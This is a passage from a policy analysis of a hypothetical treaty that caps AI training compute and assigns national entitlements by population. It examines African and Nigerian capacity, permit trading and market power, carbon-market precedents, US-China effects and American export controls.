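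Countries with better infrastructure tend to have smaller entitlements. South Africa has the largest grid and data-centre industry of the five. In 2025, Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and about 9,000 more in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. The South African GPUs would cover about half of the country's entitlement under the 10²⁸ cap if they performed like H100s and were used only for training.

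Kenya has steady geothermal power. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion data centre there, with a first phase of 100 megawatts. That phase could hold 90,000 H100-equivalents, sixteen times Kenya's entitlement under the 10²⁸ cap, but the companies may not build it.

Ethiopia's state utility has some experience with this kind of load because it has sold several hundred megawatts to bitcoin miners. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has one of the world's best hydropower sites, on the Congo River, but only about a fifth of its people have electricity. In Nigeria, the developer Kasi Cloud is planning a campus of about 100 megawatts in Lagos, which would easily accommodate the smaller entitlement.

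People often say that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute, usually without citing a count of chips. The figure may have begun as an estimate for data centres of all kinds, most of which contain ordinary servers. The two measures can differ a lot. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) records a panel discussion in which Fabro Steibel, head of a Brazilian technology institute, said Brazil had 1 percent of the world's data centres but only 0.2 percent of its computing power.

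A rough check suggests that the claim about Africa is true and probably generous. One percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000. Cassava's whole programme would add about 12,000 GPUs, or 0.06 percent of the 20 million if each matched an H100. Africa would need sixteen more programmes of that size to reach 1 percent.

Skills and supply chains are harder to measure. Liu and Turobov find that companies from many African countries occupy few positions in the AI supply chain, often in only one or two of its fourteen layers. Of the five countries above, they profile only South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

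### What Nigeria would need

Nigeria has the largest entitlement in Africa, and whether it could realistically use it depends on the size of the cap. The calculation below again assumes B200 chips. It also assumes that a complete data centre costs about $25 million per megawatt, based on JLL's estimate that India needs $110 billion to add 4.4 gigawatts. An AI data centre could cost considerably more, since JLL's figure includes ordinary ones.

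| | Cap of 10²⁸ FLOP | Cap equal to the present total |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement in H100-equivalents | 23,000 | 580,000 |
| B200 chips | 9,200 | 232,000 |
| Price of the chips | $280–370 million | $7–9.3 billion |
| Power | 26 MW | 640 MW |
| Share of the 4.5 GW that typically reaches the grid | 0.6% | 14% |
| Complete data centre | $640 million | $16 billion |
| Share of the 2025 federal budget (about $36 billion) | 2% | 44% |

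Under the 10²⁸ cap, Nigeria would need only one medium-sized data centre to use its entitlement. The data centre would need little power, but the national grid fails often, so the operator would probably build its own gas-fired plant. Many Nigerians have no electricity, and under the larger cap the data centre would use a seventh of the country's supply.

The budget comparison makes even the small project look easier to afford than it is. DT Next's *Two speed AI* notes that wages and debt service take up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies. If that were true of Nigeria, $640 million would be 9 percent of the rest of the federal budget. Replacing the chips about every five years would cost another $55–75 million a year. Private investors could pay instead, but they would want customers for the finished models, and Nigeria has no large AI developer yet.

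### Building, renting and pooling

A data centre at home would give a country the most control. Its government could inspect the site, tax it and reserve time for local researchers, and a power plant built for it might also serve other customers. But construction takes years, and the Indian programme shows that a government can acquire tens of thousands of chips before it has users for them.

Renting chips abroad would be much faster. At the rental price of $1.45 an hour used earlier, 23,000 H100-equivalents would cost Nigeria about $290 million a year. If displaced American chips lowered rental prices by a sixth to a third, the bill would fall to between $195 million and $245 million. Nigeria could start with a few hundred chips and rent more as its developers gained experience. Distance isn't a serious obstacle, because the fast connections needed for training are all inside the data centre.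 A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which an ordinary fibre line could transfer to Nigeria in a few hours.

However, renting would be pointless if the treaty counted training by location, because a Nigerian company's run in Virginia would use the scarce American entitlement and leave Nigeria's untouched. To avoid this, governments would have to let countries count runs abroad against their own entitlements, and inspectors would have to check who the customer really was.

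Pooling entitlements would help small countries most. Under the 10²⁸ cap, Kenya's entitlement is too small for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a single year, but Kenya and Ethiopia together could do two. One data centre of about 140 megawatts could use all of sub-Saharan Africa's entitlement under that cap, and would cost roughly $3.5 billion by JLL's ratio. The Tony Blair Institute recommends shared regional compute for countries with weak grids, such as Chad, because they may not be able to build their own soon.

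Steibel proposes an international alliance modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. One group would raise the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would distribute the purchases. So far, Canada and the United Kingdom have committed only $10 million to a shared compute network, enough to rent about 800 H100s for a year.

A shared site would also need rules about who may use it and when. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) lists what members would have to settle, including contributions, priorities, a formula for dividing compute and a way to resolve disputes. Without clear rules, the largest contributors could control the whole pool. Dividing compute by population would settle only some of these issues. Nigeria would bring 18 percent of the region's entitlement, but another country might supply the electricity and foreign donors might supply the chips, and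 each could reasonably ask for more time on the machines. The treaty would also have to let members transfer their entitlements to the host country.

### Whether entitlements would attract investment

Supporters of the rule could argue that countries with unused entitlements wouldn't have to pay for any of this themselves. American companies have the money and engineers to build elsewhere. Once they had used up the American entitlement, legal permission to train would be among the scarcest things they needed, and they could get it in Nigeria or Ethiopia but not in Virginia.

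In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model of data centres, the time needed to get power matters most to investors, while tax breaks and energy prices are secondary. The model assumes no cap on training compute, so it leaves out the value of permission to train. But a company choosing among countries with spare entitlement would still want power quickly. India would probably attract far more of the investment than the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and within Africa, Kenya's geothermal sites and Ethiopia's dams would have an advantage over Nigeria's grid.

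The size of the cap also limits how much investors would build. Under the 10²⁸ cap, they would need only about 140 megawatts in all of sub-Saharan Africa for training. If companies could buy entitlements and keep using their existing American chips, many would have no reason to build there.

### The case for adoption

In November 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argued that poorer governments should be wary of expensive AI industrial policy, because many already have high public debt and they often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. The center sees a better opportunity in adopting AI to improve public administration and in making it easier for businesses to use it productively.

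The population rule would make that advice more attractive. A Kenyan hospital or Nigerian bank could use finished models without an entitlement, and the chips displaced from American training should make those models cheaper to use. Poor countries could use them much more than they do now. According to the World Bank, low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, while middle-income countries accounted for more than 40 percent.

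Earlier technology programmes support the center's caution. DT Next reports that few of the technology parks and incubators in Africa and Asia have achieved much, and that they succeed only when they have links to established supply chains. A training centre without local developers could fail in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's also warns that the high initial costs of AI will force governments with weak finances to choose between more fiscal risk and delay.

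Adoption leaves countries dependent on foreign companies. Connerly reports the concern that countries without affordable compute lose bargaining power over price and access, and can't build, test or audit AI systems themselves. But testing and auditing take far less compute than frontier training, so a small national or regional cluster could meet much of that need.

The center's argument is also mainly about public money. Holding an entitlement costs nothing, so a government could spend its budget on adoption while private developers, regional partners or foreign buyers used the entitlement to train models.

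## Tracing who gains when entitlements can be sold

If the treaty lets countries sell permits, each a right to use a stated amount of training compute, a country can profit from its entitlement without having its own chips. With free trade, most training would probably stay in the United States, and American companies would buy permits from countries such as India and Nigeria. At a permit price of $1 per chip-hour, India could earn up to about $9 billion a year. But the price is hard to predict, and sellers of carbon permits have earned far less than forecasters expected.

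### How trade separates payment from training

Suppose an American developer would gain $3 from one more hour of training on an H100, after paying for the chip, and an Indian developer would gain $0.50. Permits sell for $1 an hour. If the American developer starts with the permit, it trains, because selling would bring in only $1. If the Indian developer starts with the permit, it sells to the American developer, because selling earns twice as much as training. The American developer trains in both cases, so the initial allocation affects only who ends up with the $1.

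*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) proved a general version of this result for pollution. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) calls it the independence property, meaning that in a competitive market the final distribution of permits doesn't depend on the initial one, and the total cost of meeting the cap is as low as possible. Politicians can therefore hand out permits to win support without weakening the cap. In 1990, for example, the US Senate gave extra sulphur permits to Ohio's coal-burning power companies and gained the support of one of the state's senators.

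For a country, the result comes down to one formula:

**net payment = permit price × (training done − entitlement)**

A negative answer means that the country receives money. The population rule sets the entitlement, and the market determines the other two terms.

Without trade, the United States could do only 4.2 percent of the training allowed under the cap, and the rest would move abroad or not happen. If the cap equalled present training and no other country did more than now, the world's training would fall by more than two-thirds. Trade would keep training at the cap, because American developers would buy the permits that others left unused. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore need a much lower cap with trade than without it.

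Trading permits can't raise the total compute the cap allows. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would cover only about 800,000 H100s worldwide, no matter how many permits American companies bought.

### What countries would pay and receive

The example below makes the following assumptions:

- The world has 20 million H100-equivalents, which run all year.
- Every country uses 30 percent of its chips for training, the low end of the range estimated earlier.
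- The cap equals that amount of training, and each country keeps training as much as it does now.
- Every permit sells at the same price, and countries sell all the permits they don't need.

Six million chips, each training for 8,760 hours a year, would supply about 53 billion chip-hours, or 6.3 for each of 8.3 billion people. The United States would use 72 percent of the chip-hours but receive 4.2 percent, so it would have to buy about 36 billion chip-hours a year.

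| | Chip-hours bought or sold | Permit price of $0.25 | Permit price of $1 | Permit price of $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | buys 36 billion | pays $9 billion | pays $36 billion | pays $143 billion |
| India | sells 8.6–9.2 billion | receives $2.1–2.3 billion | receives $8.6–9.2 billion | receives $34–37 billion |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | sells 8.1–8.3 billion | receives $2.0–2.1 billion | receives $8.1–8.3 billion | receives $32–33 billion |
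| China | sells 3.7 billion | receives $0.9 billion | receives $3.7 billion | receives $15 billion |
| Nigeria | sells 1.5 billion | receives $0.4 billion | receives $1.5 billion | receives $6 billion |
| Value of one person's share | 6.3 | $1.60 | $6.30 | $25 |

At $1, the American payment would be about 5 percent of what the largest American technology companies are investing in 2026. Each year, India would earn about eight times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, though that is only about $6 a person. Nigeria's income would equal about 4 percent of its federal budget. If training used 40 percent of the world's chips instead of 30, every payment would be a third larger.

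China's result is the least certain. If its share of compute were 15 percent instead of 10, it would sell only about 1 billion chip-hours.

### Why the permit price depends on the cap

A developer would pay for the permit on top of the chip. At the rental price of $1.45 an hour used earlier, a $1 permit would raise the cost of training to $2.45 an hour. The extra dollar buys no hardware or electricity. It is a scarcity payment, which exists only because the cap allows less training than developers want:

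**permit price = value of the last permitted hour of training − cost of the chip**

If the cap equalled the amount of training that developers wanted to do, permits would be almost worthless. India would start earning money only when demand grew beyond the cap. The next table shows how far below its unrestricted level the cap would have to hold training to produce each permit price. It assumes that demand for training has an elasticity of 1. The last column also assumes that the cap stays fixed while demand would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, the same rate as the stock of chips.

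| Permit price | Total cost per hour | Reduction in training | Time until a fixed cap produces this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $1.70 | 15% | 2 months |
| $1 | $2.45 | 41% | 7 months |
| $4 | $5.45 | 73% | 17 months |

Nobody has measured the real elasticity, but if it were 2, the cap would have to cut training by 65 percent to produce a price of $1.

The rental price of chips also affects how much permit sellers gain. If many chips that could no longer be used for training were offered for rent and the price fell by $0.30 an hour, developers could pay $0.30 more for a permit. That money would go to permit sellers instead of the owners of training chips.

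A stricter cap would raise the price but leave countries with less to sell. Under a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, India would have about 1.2 billion chip-hours a year. With an elasticity of 1, the permit price would start at about $9 per chip-hour, making India's entitlement worth about $12 billion a year. With an elasticity of 2, the price would be about $2.50 and the entitlement would be worth $3 billion. Governments that expected to sell would therefore have a financial interest in the size of the cap, whatever their views on AI safety.

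### Large sellers and few buyers

The independence property requires that no buyer or seller can influence the price. That is doubtful here because India would own about a quarter of the permits for sale, and the United States would make roughly nine-tenths of the purchases.

Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a permit market with one dominant company. A dominant seller holds permits back to raise the price, and a dominant buyer buys fewer to keep it low. As Chavez and Stranlund (2003) summarise the result, trade no longer minimises total costs, and the outcome depends on who initially received the permits. According to Hahn and Stavins, in later models with several dominant companies, the market works properly only if each of them starts with exactly as many permits as it would want to use. A division by population is very far from that, because the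 United States would get 4 percent of the permits but use about 72 percent, and India would get 18 percent but use about 1 percent.

At a price of $1, with rental prices unchanged, India would gain by withholding permits on its own only if the elasticity were below about 0.4. If India, China and sub-Saharan Africa acted together, their spare permits would make up about 40 percent of the world's total, and they would gain by withholding some at any elasticity below about 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would earn most by withholding 15 percent of the world's permits. The price would almost double to $1.94, their income would rise by a fifth, and the world would do 15 percent less training. Such an alliance would be hard to maintain because dozens of African governments would have to agree, and each could earn more by quietly selling all its permits.

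Buyers may have the stronger position. Most sellers have few chips, so a permit they haven't sold by the end of the year is worth almost nothing to them. If the US government bought permits for all American companies, it could offer a very low price and still get most of what it wanted. Companies buying separately would compete more, but a handful of developers do much of the training and could coordinate.

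Sellers could protect themselves with a minimum price or by saving permits for later years. Hahn and Stavins cite research suggesting that large buyers can't hold the price down for long when permits can be saved, because sellers expect them to come back and pay more. But a developer might buy more permits than it needs in order to raise its rivals' costs. This could be a serious problem in AI, because a competitor without permits couldn't legally train a new model.

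### Governments that restrict sales or don't sell

A ban on selling to a rival country affects the outcome only if the rival wants to buy. China would be a seller at present holdings, so a ban on selling to it would change little until its share of training exceeded 17 percent. If China refused to sell to Americans, the effect would come sooner, removing permits equal to about a tenth of present American training. If India also refused, the loss would be about a third. Either government might have security reasons for refusing.

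Governments may also decline to sell because they want to promote domestic industry, so Hahn and Stavins see no reason to assume that states simply minimise costs. India, for example, could keep its permits for future Indian developers even if selling them paid better. Companies sometimes don't trade either. In a sample of 87 American refineries that could trade credits for lead in petrol, a fifth made no trades in 1983 and 1984.

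Free permits could also help a developer that can't borrow. Suppose the Indian government gave a startup permits for 100 chip-hours. At $1 each, the startup could sell 59 of them and use the money to rent chips for the other 41 chip-hours. Without the permits it might not have trained at all, so the initial allocation of permits would move a little training to India even if permits could be traded freely.

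### Surplus permits under the Kyoto Protocol

The closest precedent for selling national entitlements is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited the emissions of 38 industrialised countries. For 2008 to 2012, each country received permits based on its past emissions, usually those of 1990, and could sell what it didn't need.

Russia and Ukraine received far more emissions allowances than they could use because their heavy industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union. Russia's emissions in 2007 were 34 percent below the 1990 level, according to the Finnish research institute FIIA (2017). Critics called the surplus "hot air" because selling it would let buyers emit more without the seller making new cuts.

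Forecasters expected the surplus to be very valuable. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* valued it at $22 billion to $170 billion in its central scenario. In *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, Persson and Azar (2003) thought Russia and Ukraine could dominate the market and raise the price, but doubted that other governments would willingly pay billions for permits that represented no reduction in emissions.

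Countries with surplus emission permits under the Kyoto Protocol sold few of them. Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012) put the total surplus at 13.1 billion permits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Russia had 5.9 billion of these and Ukraine 2.6 billion. After Canada withdrew from the treaty, the countries that were short of permits needed only 11.5 million. Sellers had found buyers for just 314 million, in 56 deals. Even if every one had sold at €15, the top of the price range for 2008 to 2011, all sellers together would have earned less than €5 billion. By mid-2012, the price had fallen below €2.

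Using the final accounts, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) reach similar results in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. They estimate the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year and find that only nine of the 36 countries that fully took part emitted more than their limits.

One cause of the surplus of emission permits under the Kyoto Protocol was that the United States never joined. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the surplus from 2.4 billion to about 1.4 billion tonnes a year. A compute treaty would depend much more on the United States, because almost all the demand for permits would come from there. If it stayed out, India and Nigeria would have entitlements to sell but hardly any buyers.

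Kyoto also created more permits than its members needed in total, which lowered the permits' value. The population rule would avoid this problem if the cap on compute were tight. India would have spare permits but the world as a whole wouldn't, so India's permits would keep their value.

If negotiators created too many permits, they would find it hard to take them back. The Dutch research agency PBL warned that cancelling Russia's surplus against its will might drive Russia out of the climate treaty. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* reports that Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan strongly opposed a later decision to prevent new surpluses.

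### Over-allocation in Europe's carbon market

The European Union's market for company emissions permits shows how sensitive prices are to a small surplus. When the market opened in 2005, regulators had only rough estimates of companies' emissions. According to ETC/ACC (2007), they issued about 3 percent more permits than companies needed in the first two years. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reports that the price fell from €30 on 24 April 2006 to €11.50 on 2 May, after several governments published lower-than-expected emissions figures.

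Errors in a compute market could be much larger than 3 percent. If negotiators thought that training used 40 percent of the world's chips when it actually used 30 percent, they would issue a third too many permits, and the permit price would at first be close to zero.

If the cap stayed fixed, demand growing 2.6-fold a year would correct that mistake by using up the extra third in less than four months. Europe's surplus lasted much longer. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) put it at around 2 billion permits at the start of 2013 and projected that it would exceed 2.6 billion by 2020. If the cap on compute rose with the world's stock of chips, an initial surplus could last just as long.

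European regulators responded by proposing a reserve that would adjust the supply of permits based on how many were in circulation, according to a European Parliament summary. They also tightened the cap, and Christoph notes that emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 percent. A compute treaty could include such a reserve from the start, but it would need reliable figures on training in every member country.

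### Whether today's sellers would still have permits to sell

Countries with unused entitlements may need them later. Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, studied this problem for carbon with data on 162 countries. They divided the remaining carbon budget, the carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit, so that total emissions per person since 1850 would be equal across countries. They discounted past emissions by 2 percent a year. Most rich countries had already used more than their share, so their remaining entitlements were negative.

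Hale and colleagues then simulated emissions up to 2050 if poorer countries caught up with the average income of advanced economies in 2022. With a budget of 500 billion tonnes, which gives an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, some countries would leave 180 billion tonnes unused. The other countries' excess emissions and past debts would come to 1,073 billion tonnes. The unused shares would cover only 17 percent of that amount, or 38 percent if every country's emissions grew with income as slowly as those of advanced economies.

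A larger budget changes the result a lot. With 1,350 billion tonnes, which gives an even chance of staying below 2°C, the unused shares would cover 82 percent of the gap, or 157 percent with the cleaner pattern of growth. These figures compare quantities without modelling a market, so they don't include a price.

India could similarly become a buyer of compute permits. By 2030, its planned AI data centres could hold about 5.9 million H100-equivalents. If India used 30 percent of them for training, it would need permits for about 1.8 million, but it would receive only 1.1 million under a cap fixed at the level in the payment example. African countries would probably remain sellers for longer because they are building far less capacity.

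Counting past use, as Hale and colleagues do, would be much harsher on the United States than dividing compute annually. If world training compute has grown 2.6-fold a year and the United States has always used 72 percent of it, the country would need about 26 years of entitlements to make up for its past use. This assumes that older use counts in full and that the cap stays at the present level.

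### Who receives the money inside a country

An income of $6 a person benefits people only if their government spends it well or passes it on. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments sold emission permits, often in secret. *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (Aldrich and Koerner, 2012) describes how Slovakia sold 15 million permits at €5.05 each to a newly created company, Interblue, which resold them for at least €8 each, so Slovakia missed out on more than €44 million. Ukraine later cancelled two deals for a total of 150 million permits because of concerns about secrecy and resale.

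Many sellers promised to spend the money on reducing emissions, through "green investment schemes". The treaty didn't require this or define which projects counted. Hungary announced that it might use the revenue to deal with a budget crisis, but later dropped the idea.

Ukraine sold 30 million permits to Japan for $375 million in 2009. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that an audit for the next government alleged the misuse of about $290 million from permit sales. According to DW's *Abuse of power* (2010), prosecutors charged the former prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, with illegally using the money to fill gaps in the pension fund. She denied the charge and called it politically motivated. According to Kyiv Post's *Prosecutors*, prosecutors later disputed that the money had gone only to pensions. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Audit of the state budget funds* found that the next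 government's spending in 2010 and 2011 was legal but badly managed by the responsible ministry.

A compute treaty could require governments to publish every sale, including the price and the final buyer. That would make deals like Slovakia's much harder to hide, but it wouldn't control how a government spent the money.

### Selling, leasing and auctioning

A government could sell its permits for many years at once. At an interest rate of 10 percent, ten yearly payments of $9 billion would be worth about $61 billion today if the first came immediately. Buyers would pay less if they doubted the treaty would last. With a one-in-five chance of collapse each year, the permits would be worth about $32 billion. A long sale would also let one government spend money that its successors might need. India might have to buy permits back at a higher price by 2030.

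Leasing for a year at a time avoids most of this. Collinge and Oates proposed rental permits for pollution in *Efficiency in pollution control in the short and long runs* (1982). With yearly leases, Nigeria could earn money now and lease out fewer permits once it had developers who needed them. However, its income would vary with the lease price, and American companies would find it harder to plan data centres that take years to build. A mixture of one-year and three-year leases might suit both sides better.

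The third option is for an international body to auction all the permits and pay every person in the world an equal share of the revenue. At $1 a chip-hour, each person would receive $6.30 a year. National totals would be the same as with direct sales at that price. India's population, for example, would receive $9.4 billion, and Indian developers would pay at most $0.8 billion for their permits. But no government could hold permits back to raise the price or sell them cheaply to a favoured company.

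Sending small payments to 8.3 billion people would be difficult. Many have no bank account, and fees could take much of a $6 payment, so the body might have to pay once every few years or allow governments to distribute the money under supervision. Governments would also lose revenue they could have spent on data centres or schools. An auction would still have few buyers, and without a minimum price the large American developers could agree to bid low.

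## Assessing how power between states would shift

Governments care about which countries can build the most capable models, as well as which would earn money from selling permits under the population rule. If countries couldn't trade permits, China could legally do about four times as much training as the United States. But the United States would still have most of the world's chips, and it and its allies would control the supply of new ones. China would therefore benefit most if the cap were tight enough that it could use its full share with chips it already has.

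### Training rights, chips and chip supply

A country's power in AI depends on how much training it is allowed to do, how many chips it has, and how much influence it has over who can buy more. At present almost nobody needs permission to train, so only chips and their supply matter. The population rule would limit each country's training in proportion to its population, but it would not move any chips or change any export controls.

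| | Share of training rights | Share of the world's AI chips, by performance | Role in chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | Designs most AI chips and licenses their export |
| China | 17.0% | 10% | Makes weaker chips, mostly for itself |
| India | 17.8% | 0.3–1.5% | Minor |
| European Union | 5.4% | 3–6% | The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines |
| South Korea | 0.6% | No good estimate | Makes most of the memory for AI chips |
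| Taiwan | 0.3% | No good estimate | Manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.14% | 0.3–2.5% | None |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 0.3–1.5% | Trading hub |

The rule would increase the American lead in running finished models. If every country now uses 40 percent of its chips for training, the United States has about 8.6 million H100-equivalents for running models, seven times as many as China. With the cap set at the present level of training, the United States would have to switch most of its training chips to running models, which would give it about 14.1 million for that purpose. If China switched chips to training to use its whole entitlement, it would have only 640,000 left to run models, and the United States would have 22 times as many. A country needs these chips to use AI in its companies and armed forces, so better models alone might not make China stronger.

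### American and Chinese training under the rule

China would overtake the United States in training even without new chips, unless American companies could buy permits. The table uses the same assumptions, except in the last row.

| H100-equivalents used for training | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.8 million | 800,000 |
| Population rule, China trains as much as now | 340,000 | 800,000 |
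| Population rule, China uses its whole entitlement | 340,000 | 1.4 million |
| Population rule with free trade in permits | about 5.8 million | about 800,000 |
| Population rule with a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, no trade | 33,000 | 135,000 |

Better methods could offset some of this. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a ten-month American lead in methods would make up for China doing 2.4 times as much training. Offsetting a fourfold difference would take a lead of about fifteen months. American developers might struggle to keep such a lead, because the experiments needed to find better methods would also count against the cap.

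If countries could trade permits freely, American companies could do as much training as they do now, but about 94 percent of it would depend on permits from abroad. A seller could refuse to renew them during a diplomatic dispute. China alone could withhold only about a tenth of what American companies need, so a larger cut would require other sellers to join it. Long leases from many countries would reduce the risk.

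### Whether China could fill its entitlement

If the cap equaled the compute now used for training, China would need about 560,000 more H100-equivalents for training to use its whole entitlement. It could move chips over from inference or add new ones. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, so eight months of production at that rate would be enough.

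Keeping up with a growing cap would be much harder. By the same estimate, Nvidia will make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4 percent in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, even with very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

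Huawei accounted for about half of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If the other companies' cards are as powerful as Huawei's, all Chinese makers together could supply around 5 percent of the world's new compute in 2026.

Suppose that figure averages 4 percent over the next few years, China imports nothing, and the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. China's share of the stock would fall from 10 percent to about 6 percent after one year and 5 percent after two. If the cap grew at the same rate, China could not use its full entitlement after the first year, even if it used every chip for training. If it still used 40 percent of its chips for training, it would do no more training than the United States once its share of the stock fell to about 4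 percent.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

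SemiAnalysis' older *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about China. It calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year for Huawei if their advanced plants made nothing else. That may be true, but the dies are of little use for training without fast memory.

Half of the chips Huawei plans to ship in 2026 are also poorly suited to training. They are a version of the Ascend 950 that has slower memory and that Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a request. China could run its models on these and save its Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

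Large clusters also let a developer finish a training run sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. An annual allowance wouldn't limit how quickly a country could use it, so an American company could use much of the US allowance in a few weeks and release its model first.

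None of these shortages would matter much under a tight cap. At 10²⁸ FLOP, China would need only 7 percent of its current chips to use its whole entitlement. The tighter the cap, the less American export controls would affect how much China trains, although they would still limit how many people and companies its models can serve.

### Export controls alongside a treaty

The population rule wouldn't require anyone to sell chips. The United States could accept that China has 17 percent of the world's training rights and still refuse to supply it with chips, unless China insisted on access to them as a condition of joining.

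Current American policy allows some chip sales to China on strict terms. The January 2026 rules in the Federal Register limit China to half of what American customers buy and require the seller to show that the exports won't take factory capacity away from American customers. In practice China buys much less than the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero. Beijing is partly responsible, because it is still holding up the H200 chips in Hong Kong.

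A treaty would let the United States and China bargain over chips and permits. American developers would want permits and Chinese developers would want better chips, so the United States could allow more chip exports in return for a long lease on China's unused permits. The United States would have the stronger position, because it could buy permits from India, Nigeria and many other countries, while China has no other source of comparable chips.

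The same leverage would work on other sellers. India would need Nvidia's chips to train its own models instead of selling its permits. An American government could offer export licences only to countries that sold permits cheaply to American companies. That would take back some of the income and influence the population rule gives poorer countries. A treaty would have to guarantee access to chips to prevent this.

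### The country ceilings of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already tried to limit how much AI compute other countries could have. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. In *The Final Countdown*, Zipp (2025) counts 18 trusted countries that were exempt from the limits and around 150 that were subject to them. The third group, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes such as China, could expect Washington to refuse them compute.

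According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, each country in the middle group could import chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much if it made satisfactory security commitments to Washington, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

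The Diffusion Rule set the same ceiling for every country in the group, so India, with 1.48 billion people, could import as many chips as Singapore, with about 6 million. The table compares this ceiling with the entitlements under the population rule, although the ceiling covers chips for any purpose and the entitlements cover only training.

| H100-equivalents | Diffusion Rule ceiling | Entitlement under a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP | Entitlement under a cap equal to the present total |
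|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50,000 | 141,000 | 3.6 million |
| Indonesia | 50,000 | 27,000 | 690,000 |
| Nigeria | 50,000 | 23,000 | 580,000 |
| Brazil | 50,000 | 20,000 | 510,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 50,000 | 1,100 | 28,000 |
| Singapore | 50,000 | 560 | 14,000 |

Approved companies could get far more chips than the country ceiling allowed. An approved company from a middle-group country could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Approved companies from trusted countries could place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in a middle-group country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, kept these amounts separate from the country ceilings, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial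 Intelligence Diffusion*. A large American cloud company could therefore have had more chips in a country than the country's own companies combined.

This fit the rule's purpose. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential "that the world’s AI runs on American rails". The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Under a population treaty without such a control, a country could buy or steal a model it had no right to train.

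Nvidia and several other companies publicly opposed the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The research firm Kharon quotes BIS as saying that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS also thought the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

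The government never enforced the ceilings, so they provide no evidence on whether national limits work. They do show that a country controlling chip supply can plan such limits without a treaty, and that ranking countries by how much Washington trusts them causes resentment. A population formula would avoid the ranking, but it would take away Washington's power to reward its allies.

### New American curbs in Southeast Asia and Brazil

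Since dropping the Diffusion Rule, the United States has concentrated on Chinese companies, including those that use chips in other countries. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that an advanced chip needs a licence if its user's parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chip is.

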